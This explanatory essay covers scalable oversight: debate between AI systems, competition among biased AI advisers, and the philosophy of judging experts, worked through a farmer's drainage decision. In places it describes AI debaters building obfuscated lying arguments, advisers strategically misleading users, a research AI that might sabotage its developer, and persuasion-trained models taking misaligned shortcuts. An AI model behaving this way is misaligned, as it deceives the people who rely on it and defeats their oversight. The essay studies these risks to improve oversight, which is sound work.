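An expert or a panel can catch an AI's mistakes only if they know something the AI doesn't. Fewer people will be able to do this as AI systems improve, but a second copy of the AI would know as much as the first. In a debate, the second copy looks for the first one's mistakes and points them out to a human judge, who then has the easier job of deciding which copy is right.

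### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the following procedure:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly as much reward as the loser loses.

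The last rule makes the debate zero-sum, so neither system gains by covering up the other's mistakes. Neither has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer, but the judge is most useful when their answers conflict.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, an AI that practises debating will learn to tell the truth, because its opponent would expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting. They meant debate mainly as a way to train an AI, which could then answer without debating, but Ana could also judge a debate about her own fields.

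### A debate about Ana's fields

Under the earlier scoring, a lease worth 6 to Ana beats farming if the chance of failure is above 40%, so the two advisers could debate whether the chance is above 40%.

Adviser A says it is, because the water table has been rising for ten years and will soon reach the crop roots. Adviser B replies that the rise comes from a silted ditch, and that clearing the ditch would lower the water table again. A answers that clearing it wouldn't help, because in an ordinary January the river covers the pipe where the ditch empties. B objects that A took its river levels from a gauge above the weir, while the pipe is below it, where the river is half a metre lower. A maintains that the river covers the pipe even there. Ana can settle this in January with a measuring stick.

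The judge never has to assess the flood model. Each reply attacks one premise and accepts the rest. A skilled debater attacks the weakest premise it can find, so the premises that nobody attacked are probably sound. If adviser B had a better objection than the one about the ditch, it should have raised it, because under the rules an adviser who switches to another line of argument loses.

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell which opening move is best, but she can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players, and the result is some evidence about the opening.

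Many forecasts combine a lot of weak clues, so a flaw in one clue doesn't refute the forecast. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### Following one path through a long argument

Suppose A's forecast depends on 1,024 basic facts all being true. A divides them into two halves and states what each half shows. B says which half contains a mistake, and A divides that half in the same way. Each step halves the number of facts in dispute, so after ten steps only one is left, and Ana checks it. An argument with about a million facts would take only 20 steps.

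In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little of a debate a judge needs to read. In one of their procedures, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. If there are 1,024 steps, the judge reads 10 bits (yes-or-no symbols) to find the disputed step, and 3 more for the step's result and its two inputs. They also proved that if the answer depends on all of 1,024 facts, the judge must read at least 10 bits under any procedure. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

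### What complexity theory says about debate

Complexity theory classifies questions by the computing resources needed to answer them. Irving and colleagues used it to show how much a judge could gain from a debate. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

A single adviser can propose a solution for this judge to check. The questions they can settle together form the class NP. A large sudoku is an example, since it is hard to solve but easy to check. In symbols, the answer to a question q is yes if

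∃x H(q, x)

which says that some statement x makes the judge H accept. With a second adviser who replies, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so x now has to survive every possible reply y. Each further exchange adds another pair of these symbols. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge decide any question in PSPACE. This class contains everything a computer can work out with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

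One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge can test one number quickly but cannot test them all. In a debate, A states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and B says which. They keep halving until a single number is left for the judge to test. B has no winning reply to a true total, so A does best by telling the truth.

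Optimal play means each debater always finds its best statement, however much computing that takes. In the prime example, B has to know the correct count for every range that comes up. The debaters must also be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would arrange this by training a model against itself. The judge must also get the final check right.

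Real systems can at best come close to optimal play, and in their 2018 paper Irving and colleagues only hope that debaters who come close will be honest. Training might also cycle between honesty and lying. Once both debaters learn to be honest, they may forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and one may start lying again. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

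### Flaws that neither side can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter a lot. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had looked for ways a non-expert judge could get correct answers from experts. In a 2020 follow-up, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate. They call this an obfuscated argument and found examples for every physics question they were studying.

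Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but the honest one can't say which without learning something about the factors that nobody knows how to find. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range, and at each step the honest one still can't identify the false claim. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because a judge could learn to recognise it. They consider the physics examples harder to tell apart from honest arguments.

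In Ana's case, suppose one of A's 1,024 facts is false. B has seen many similar fields and knows the conclusion is wrong, but cannot tell which fact is false. At each of the ten steps, B has to guess which half contains it. Its chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 1,024, so Ana will almost certainly check a true fact and A will win.

She can't solve this by distrusting all long arguments, since honest arguments can be just as long. Even if A's facts were all true, a dishonest B could claim there was a flaw somewhere. In both cases she would see a complicated argument, an opponent who disputes it, and a fact that she checks and finds to be true.

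B could try to explain how it knows the conclusion is wrong, but its knowledge may come from experience with many fields, and it can't turn that experience into steps for Ana to check. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justifiably 90% confident far more often than they can write an argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson.

Some researchers conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only answers to problems in a complexity class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. The debaters could then write out their whole arguments for a checker to go through, and most of the theoretical gain over a single adviser disappears.

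### Writing the argument out in full

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) changes the rules of debate so that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computing, even against a liar with an unlimited amount. The number of human judgments needed also stays constant as the argument gets longer. One example is an AI that drafts contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. With debate, a person could train it by judging a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract.

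The condition is that the debaters can write out their reasoning in full, in steps that a careful person with enough time could check. One debater does this, the other points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step. Because the whole argument is written out, no flaw can be in an unstated step. For Ana, A would have to justify the whole drainage forecast in writing, including whatever it had learned from experience. It may not be possible to justify some good forecasts this way.

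The 2023 method also works for processes that involve chance, which the original procedure handled badly. Under the original, a dishonest debater could describe 15 years of weather in which each wet winter was plausible but the whole run was extremely unlikely.

### Prover and estimator

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept the method of following one path but gave the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator only assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim to examine further and marks its probability as too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward, which is larger when the estimator's error is larger. This repeats until the last round, when a human judgment settles the claim.

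This removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument. Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover gains very little. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw, because the prover has to show where the estimates are wrong.

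An honest prover can count on winning provided it can answer every smaller claim correctly itself and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ (rho). If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

Suppose Ana has 12 test wells, 8 of which point to failure, and the prover concludes that most of the wells do. At least two of the eight readings would have to be wrong to overturn this conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each reading has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. The paper makes the same calculation for a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If the conclusion needed all eight readings to be right, ρ would be 8.

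The argument from 1,024 facts does badly by this measure because all the facts must be true, which makes ρ equal to 2 at each halving. According to the paper, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ten rounds would therefore take about 2^10, or 1,024, debates, as many as there are facts. The method saves work mainly when the evidence overlaps enough that one mistake doesn't matter much.

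A prover that can find only unstable arguments loses even when it is right and both sides know it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a well-trained estimator can still, on average, beat a prover that gives false answers. But their guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and Ana has only one. Their proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Their procedure for constructing it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find the estimator some other way. The upper limit they prove on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

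The theory is still changing. In July 2026 the researchers published a revised version that corrects an error in the main theorem. The error came from how an earlier preprint defined stability.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods rely on the judge's answers. If Ana occasionally misreads a measuring stick, she can repeat the measurement, and training over many debates evens out such random mistakes. Systematic mistakes are more serious because debaters can exploit them, as Voudouris warned. Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people judge an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, training people to judge better, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

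In May 2025 Irving proposed a way to make debate withstand some systematic human errors. He assumed that the human is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The debater trying to refute a claim may replace the human's answers on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater wins only if its argument would still hold after any such replacement.

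Suppose the share is 1%. If A's whole case depended on Ana's inspection of the pipe, B would replace that one answer and win. A would need a case that still held if she were wrong about the pipe, perhaps because well readings and old flood records supported the same conclusion.

Irving described his remedy as partial. One difficulty is that Ana's 1% error rate depends on which questions she is asked. Out of 10,000 everyday questions, she might be wrong on 100. Trained debaters could end up asking her only questions like those 100, and then she could be wrong nearly every time. The developers can see which questions the debaters ask, but they still have to assume that she answers most of them correctly.

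Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure the share of errors when many of the questions have no known answers. He also wondered which arguments could still work after the replacements, and gave an analogy that made him pessimistic. In the analogy, the debaters can consult a perfect source about whether any given computer program will ever stop running. In a debate about one program, B could replace every answer about it, because that program is a tiny fraction of all possible programs. A would then lose even when it was right, unless it could prove its case without the source.

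Irving replied that larger teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, he said, developers could raise the permitted share until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it a little, though he admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example, written at the UK AI Security Institute, is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to defend four claims:

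1. Training has made the system good at debating.
2. A system that debates well gives mostly correct answers.
3. It will not become much less accurate while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The second claim depends on the judge. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a process too large to run, in which debaters lay out every possible argument and counterargument and a judge considers every branch. The developer would have to show that a real debate gives nearly the same answer as this full process, and that the full process gives true answers. Even the full process fails if the judge is systematically wrong. Since the sketch uses an AI model to imitate human judges, the developer would also have to show that the imitation is accurate. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts, and they don't think anyone can yet make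 a strong case this way.

The third and fourth claims fit Ana's situation poorly. The sketch relies on retraining the system while it is in use, in a setting where a few mistakes do little harm, but retraining would not release Ana from a 40-year lease.

The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgments. Its example is limited to AI research, where the researchers expect people to have less systematic bias.

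### When the last question is about what Ana wants

In the mathematics of debate, the human is an oracle, meaning that their answers to simple questions are assumed to be true. This assumption makes sense for the outfall pipe, because somebody else can repeat the measurement if Ana misreads it.

But suppose the advisers agree about the drainage and disagree about how much the lease is worth to her. They narrow the dispute to one question: "Which do you care about more, the land or the farming?" The theory treats this question like the one about the pipe. In a similar example from the 2018 paper, two AI systems debate whether someone should holiday in Alaska or Bali. One objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate corrects the traveller's facts but assumes that the traveller can already rank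 the two places.

If whatever Ana says is true by definition, an adviser that gets her to say "the land" by describing her grandfather's fields has won fairly, even if describing the spring sowing would have got the opposite answer. Its opponent can offer the other description but cannot show that her answer was false. Both advisers also have a reason to influence her answer, since the reward depends on it.

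If the standard is instead what she would say after a year's thought, she can be wrong, but nobody can check whether she is. Irving's remedy wouldn't help much, because if the case for the lease depended on this one answer, the opposing adviser would replace it and the case would fail whatever she really wanted.

The 2018 rules allow an adviser to argue that nobody can yet answer the question with confidence, and the judge should reward an adviser who argues this well. In the holiday example, an adviser could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. One of Ana's advisers could likewise argue that she has never had to choose between the land and the farming and doesn't yet know which she would choose. If she agrees, that adviser wins, but she still has to decide about the lease.

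## The case for consulting several AI advisers with different aims

The rules of a debate reward each adviser for winning over the judge, but outside a debate, whoever built the adviser usually cares more about what the user does next. Suppose Ana can consult two AI systems about her fields. One comes from a firm that earns a commission on wetland leases, and the other from a seed company that would lose a customer if she stopped farming. She can't fully trust either, but their opposite biases might help her. Economists have studied advisers with biases like these since the 1980s.

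### What one biased adviser reveals

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who knows something the decider doesn't and whose interests differ from the decider's. In equilibrium, when neither the adviser nor the decider could do better by changing only their own behaviour, the adviser reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose Ana wants to lease exactly the share of her wet land that will fail, and every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The leasing firm's AI knows the share and wants her to lease 12 percentage points more. If she believed any exact figure it gave, it would add 12 points, so she shouldn't believe exact figures. It can credibly tell her only whether the share is below or above 26%, and she then leases the midpoint of that range, 13% or 63%. If the true share is exactly 26%, the adviser wants her to lease 38%,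 which is 25 points from both, so either answer suits it equally. Below 26% it prefers that she lease 13%, and above 26% it prefers 63%, so it has no reason to lie.

For this setting, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number of ranges:

N = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up

Here b is the adviser's bias as a fraction of the whole scale. A bias of 1 point allows seven ranges, and a bias of 25 points or more allows only one, so Ana learns nothing from the adviser.

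An adviser can also mislead Ana even when she knows exactly how it decides what to say. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI that commits to a reporting rule in advance. Suppose Ana has ten fields, of which three will fail, and she can't tell which. The AI recommends leasing out those three and also three of the seven sound ones. Half of its recommendations are right, so she has no reason to reject them. If she follows them, she makes the right choice on seven fields, the same number as if she had kept all ten without advice.

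In one model, the user guesses the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, and the AI wants her to guess yes as often as possible. If the AI pursues this aim as well as it can, she provably gets at most 1.5 times as many right as she would without advice. If the answers are independent of each other, she gains nothing.

### What a second adviser adds

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers advisers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A decider who knows what evidence should exist and which way an adviser leans may not need a second adviser. If the leasing firm's AI doesn't show Ana its well readings, she can infer that they favour farming.

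This doesn't work if Ana has never heard of well readings. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between advisers generally isn't enough to protect an uninformed or unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can be if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. In that case, any reading that counts against the lease helps the seed company, so its AI will show Ana the reading even if she wouldn't have known to ask.

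The direction of the biases also matters when nobody can verify what the advisers say. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modelled a decider who consults two experts in turn. If both experts were biased in the same direction, consulting the second never helped. If they were biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helped, and letting them rebut each other could bring out the whole truth. The exception was very large biases, and Krishna and Morgan wrote in an earlier version (1999) that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value".

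Advisers with large biases can still be useful if the decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two or more advisers can then reveal everything in almost all cases, however strongly their interests conflict with the decider's. Suppose Ana has to decide how much land to lease and how much to spend on drains. She can ask the leasing firm about drains and a drainage contractor about the lease, because neither has a reason to mislead her about the other's business. Battaglini's proof assumes that the unknown quantities can take any combination of values, and Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) studied cases where they can't.

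### When the advisers' aims average out to the user's

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this line of research to AI. They ask when a user who consults several misaligned AI systems can do as well as she would with one that shared her aims perfectly. Their answer is that the user's utility must be close to a weighted average of the advisers' utilities. For every action a and every state of the world y,

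|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

- u(a, y) is how much the user values the result of taking action a when the facts are y.
- U₁ to Uₖ are the same measure for each of the k advisers.
- w₁ to wₖ are weights, none of them negative, that add up to 1.
- c is a constant that can shift every score by the same amount.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest remaining gap, so a smaller ε means a closer match.

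Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the advisers' utilities. Nobody has to know the weights, as long as suitable ones exist.

The paper's main example is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drug. Suppose drug A is worth 6 points to a patient and drug B is worth 4, and each adviser adds 3 points for its sponsor's drug.

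| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 6 | 4 |
| Company A's adviser | 9 | 4 |
| Company B's adviser | 6 | 7 |
| Average of the advisers | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Average minus 1.5 | 6 | 4 |

Company B's adviser prefers the worse drug. But with equal weights and c = −1.5, the average matches the doctor's scores exactly, so ε is 0.

If company B's adviser has misled the doctor into prescribing drug B, company A's adviser can raise its own score from 4 to 9 by telling her the truth. The general proof uses the same idea. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to what a perfectly aligned adviser would say, so the switch wouldn't raise the weighted average of their utilities either. Since this average is close to the user's own utility, the switch could not make her much better off.

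The advisers do have to respond to each other. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a case in which the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer each choose what to say as if the judge would hear nobody else. The prosecutor gives no information, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge will still acquit. The judge reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. If the prosecutor took the defence's strategy into account, the prosecutor would do better by revealing who is guilty, and the judge would then always be right.

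### What the user has to do

Collina and colleagues prove three main guarantees, which make different demands on the user.

In the simplest one, she talks to all the advisers, knows how each of them responds to questions, and draws the correct conclusions from what they say. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best choice that her and the advisers' information allows, then in every equilibrium she does at most 2ε worse than that choice. In the doctor's case ε is 0, so she does just as well.

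The next guarantee allows for a user who makes mistakes. In each round she honestly tells every adviser how good she currently thinks each option is. At the end she chooses partly at random. Her probability of picking an option is proportional to e^(λμ), where μ is her estimate of the option's value and λ (lambda) measures how reliably she picks the option she rates higher. With λ at 10 and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, she picks the higher-rated option 88% of the time. Her loss is at most 2ε plus allowances for this randomness (0.07 in this example, on a scale from 0 to 1) and for errors in her estimates.

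This guarantee also assumes that the user's information and the advisers' information are substitutes, meaning that having one makes the other less useful. That may not hold for Ana, because her knowledge of where her drains run could be more useful when combined with an adviser's information about river levels.

The errors in her estimates shrink as the conversation gets longer, but the proven rate is very slow. With two options, the paper's formulas require about 60 trillion rounds to bring the error limit down to 0.1 with 90% probability. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations may settle much sooner.

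In the last version, the user tries all the advisers, then uses only the one that serves her best on average. She does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser, and the proof needs no assumption about how her information relates to the advisers'. A company whose adviser she doesn't pick still cares what she does, so it has a reason to offer her a better adviser if the current one steers her away from what the company wants.

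This resembles how a business might choose an AI supplier. But Ana has only one lease to decide on, and the detection gap would make it hard for her to tell which adviser was serving her best.

### How well the tests support the theory

Collina and colleagues first tested whether a weighted average of AI systems could match a user better than any single system. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios while playing an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its scores as the user's. To create the advisers, they reworded the instructions in 100 ways and had the same model score the scenarios with each version. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single adviser's.

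That test makes a match fairly likely, since the "user" and the advisers are the same model with similar instructions. The film test used real people's average film ratings, and the best weighted average of the advisers cut the error by 71%. The weights mattered, because a plain average did worse than the best single adviser. The results were similar when the advisers had more distinct roles, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

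The researchers also compared individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys with those of nine language models. The best weighted combination of the models again came closer to the person's answers than any single model did.

These tests measure average error, while ε in the formula is the largest error over all actions and states. An average can match Ana's preferences on 99 questions and still be badly wrong about the lease. The researchers note that their proof for a user who picks one adviser requires a close match only for outcomes that could arise in equilibrium or under perfectly aligned advice, but a low average error isn't enough even for those outcomes.

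They also simulated the competition, using small tables of invented or film-based utilities and up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and sometimes no better. Adding a second adviser usually made a significant difference. But the simulated advisers were programs that searched for their best strategy, and the user knew the value of every option.

### One model for many users

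The original paper considers a single user, but companies usually sell to many people with different aims. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case. If companies can offer each person a different model, a similar averaging condition ensures that everyone does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned adviser that had only the information the relevant companies share.

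If each company must offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose one company gains a little when Ana is well informed but loses more when her neighbour is, while a second company gains a little from informing the neighbour but loses more from informing Ana. Ana and her neighbour get the same information from each model, so both companies do best by offering models that provide nothing useful. Personalisation solves this because a company can inform one of them without informing the other. With only one company, personalisation could make it easier to exploit each user, but competition prevents that in this theoretical model.

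### Whether real AI advisers would behave this way

The theorems assume that the companies reach an equilibrium, but Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof that finding just one adviser's best response to the others is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

Current language models don't seem to play these strategies unprompted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the true value of a quantity, a bias, and a rule for scoring the result, and collected over 39,000 of their messages to a decider. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. With a bias of 12 points, their messages carried 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows. Telling the models to maximise their own score made almost no difference. When told how many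 ranges to use, the models designed for step-by-step reasoning gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, so they could follow the strategy when prompted.

If Ana knew the leasing firm's AI always added 12 points, she could subtract them. But these models only had a scoring rule in their instructions, whereas a company could train an adviser to get the result it wants. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for persuading others found effective but misaligned shortcuts. Explaining the acceptable strategies to them, or first training them on clean examples, gave only fragile protection. The training could also make them worse at detecting fabricated claims. That would weaken competition between advisers, which depends on each exposing the others' errors.

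### A bias that all the advisers share

The averaging condition fails if every adviser leans the same way. Suppose running the farm herself would be worth 6 points to Ana and letting an AI service run it would be worth 5. All the AI companies gain when people rely more on AI, so every adviser adds 2 points to the second option and scores it 7. Any weighted average of their scores for that option is also 7. The constant c can't correct this, because it shifts both options equally. None of the advisers would gain by telling Ana she would do better running the farm herself.

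The doctor's advisers could also develop a shared bias. Say a mildly ill patient would get 6 points from either drug and 7 from no drug. If the doctor prescribes each drug half the time, each adviser values the result at (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5, more than the 7 it would get if she prescribed nothing. Neither adviser therefore gains by telling her that the patient doesn't need a drug.

Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to match the user's aims but make random, unrelated errors. With enough systems, these errors cancel out. For two options and two possible states of the fields, their formula shows that 254 systems are enough to bring ε down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% probability. Ana is unlikely to find 254 independently developed systems. As with a panel's estimates, averaging also wouldn't remove an error that they all share.

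### The user's own aims

Collina and colleagues' theorems assume that the user already knows how much she values each outcome and needs advice only about the facts. Suppose Ana thinks the lease is worth 6 points to her, but after a year without the wet fields she would find that it is worth only 2. Competition between her advisers gives her an accurate estimate of the chance of failure, 60%, which is all the theorems require of them. She compares 6 points for the lease with 4 for farming, so she signs the lease and ends up with 2.

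Because y can include anything uncertain, the formula could also treat what Ana would want on reflection as an unknown fact that the advisers may know more about than she does. But the weighted average would then have to match her utility whatever she turned out to want. If the leasing firm cares only about its commission and the seed company only about its sales, their scores for the lease are the same whether it is worth 10 to Ana or 0. Any weighted average of those scores is at least 5 points off in one case, so the guarantee allows a loss of 10 points, the entire scale. To get a useful guarantee, Ana would need advisers who, on average, already cared about what she wants.

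## The case that the problem only moves to the new decider

Each of these remedies gives Ana something new to judge. She has to pick a hydrologist, or decide whether to trust the people who chose a panel or trained a pair of debating AIs. In the earlier example, a hydrologist reduced undetected errors from 18% of questions to 8%, but the example assumed Ana had already found a good one. The objection is that finding a good hydrologist may be as hard for Ana as noticing the AI's mistakes.

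### The argument in steps

1. A new decider either can notice the AI's mistakes or cannot.
2. If she cannot, handing her the question gains nothing.
3. If she can, Ana still has to recognise this and choose her over the people who can't.
4. Recognising a competent hydrologist takes some knowledge of hydrology, which is what Ana lacks.
5. Ana therefore relies on signs of competence, such as a degree or a confident manner, and she can't check how reliable those signs are.
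6. She could ask someone else to choose for her, but then she has to choose that person, and the difficulty starts again.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

The argument rests mostly on step 4, which depends on how much knowledge "some" means. If Ana needed a hydrologist's full training to recognise a good hydrologist, she would have no use for one. If she needed only a little knowledge, she could find someone who knows far more than she does.

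### What a novice can go on

Hardwig, who argued that laypeople can rationally rely on experts, later called their trust at least partly blind. Goldman thinks laypeople can sometimes do better. He asks how a novice could have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert. Ana faces this question when her hydrologist puts the chance of failure at 30% and the AI puts it at 60%. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence a novice could use and finds a weakness in each.

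She could listen to the two sides argue. She can't check most of their premises or judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, but she may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. However, skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give the same impression. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating. An AI that replies instantly and fluently would do well on this test whether or not its forecast was right.

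Another approach is to count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman shows that this works only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Suppose a hydrologist predicts failure for 80% of the fields that later fail and for 40% of those that don't. If she predicts failure, Ana should double the odds she gives it, moving from 50% to 67%. If a second hydrologist with the same record independently agrees, Ana should double the odds again and move to 80%. But if the second repeats the first's prediction nine times in ten, whether it is right or wrong, her agreement adds no evidence, and Ana should stay at 67%.

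Levy doubts that Ana could tell which kind of agreement she is looking at. Scientists have to rely on one another's results, but how much they should varies by field, and only someone in the field can say when reliance has turned into herding. People who reject the consensus on climate change often use this uncertainty to claim that climate scientists agree only because of groupthink.

Goldman treats degrees, licences and ratings as another form of agreement, though they look more solid. Examiners pass people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept, so a profession can certify people who have learned its mistakes. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals' expertise was scientifically doubtful despite their credentials.

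Ana can also ask what each adviser stands to gain, which is often easier to find out. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. In it, 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Knowing the advisers' interests helps less when both sides have something to gain, and it doesn't reveal biases that a whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding.

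Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Someone who can't judge hydrology can sometimes judge a hydrologist's past answers, because a question can become easier with time. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, Ana can see which of the fields a hydrologist once wrote off are still growing wheat. But a track record can be hard to get. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how an expert's old predictions turned out, and a hydrologist who has been forecasting for only five years has no 15-year forecasts that can be checked yet.

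### Courts and their experts

Scott Brewer (1998), in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process*, was more pessimistic about several of these signs. He imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about 360 years. A dozen people who aren't mathematicians hear both groups and decide who is right. There would be little reason to trust their decision, yet American courts do something similar whenever judges or jurors have to choose between scientists who contradict each other.

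Brewer argues that a person needs to understand the aims and methods of science to choose between rival scientists for a good reason. Judges and jurors generally lack this understanding, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. Their choice is then "epistemically arbitrary", meaning roughly that they have no good reason to think they picked the expert who is right. A verdict that depends heavily on that choice is often arbitrary too, and so the law cannot justify it. Brewer says this violates "intellectual due process", his standard that courts must not reach decisions by reasoning that is arbitrary in this way.

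Demeanour is an especially poor guide to competence because, as Brewer points out, there is a lucrative market for it. Suppose half the hydrologists in Ana's area are competent, and that 70% of the competent ones and 30% of the incompetent ones seem calm and assured. If she hires one who seems assured, her chance of getting a competent one rises from 50% to 70%. Once the incompetent ones pay for coaching and 70% of them seem assured too, her chance falls back to 50%, and she can't tell that it has changed.

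Paying for an opinion is also an old practice. *Trials & tribulations* cites the US Supreme Court's remark in 1858 that opposite opinions from supposed experts could be had "in any amount". If Ana badly wanted to keep farming, she could probably consult hydrologists until one told her the fields would be fine.

Brewer's conclusion doesn't fully apply to Ana. A court imposes its verdict on other people, who can fairly demand good reasons for it. Ana is choosing for herself and bears most of the consequences, so an unreliable sign may still be worth using if it improves her odds.

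### What jurors do with a second expert

In *Daubert*, a 1993 case about scientific evidence, the US Supreme Court described opposing experts as a safeguard against bad science. This resembles the argument for competing AI advisers, since each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Psychologists have tested this safeguard with mock jurors.

In one experiment, members of the public acted as jurors and read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. His research was sound in some versions and had a flaw, such as a missing control group, in others. The prosecution called no expert, an ordinary opposing expert, or one who addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research. Opposing expert testimony made the jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, not just of the flawed research. They returned more guilty verdicts when the prosecution called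 either kind of expert, even when the defence expert's research was sound.

Jurors rated the sound research above the flawed research only if the opposing expert had discussed the methods. That difference was marginally significant, so it is weak evidence of better judgment.

Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, ran three further studies with different materials, including a sexual harassment trial and a murder trial. Again, a standard opposing expert made jurors doubt every expert without making them better at judging the research. She also tried several improvements to correct for jurors' attitudes and for how experts present their credentials, and concluded that these might help but needed more testing.

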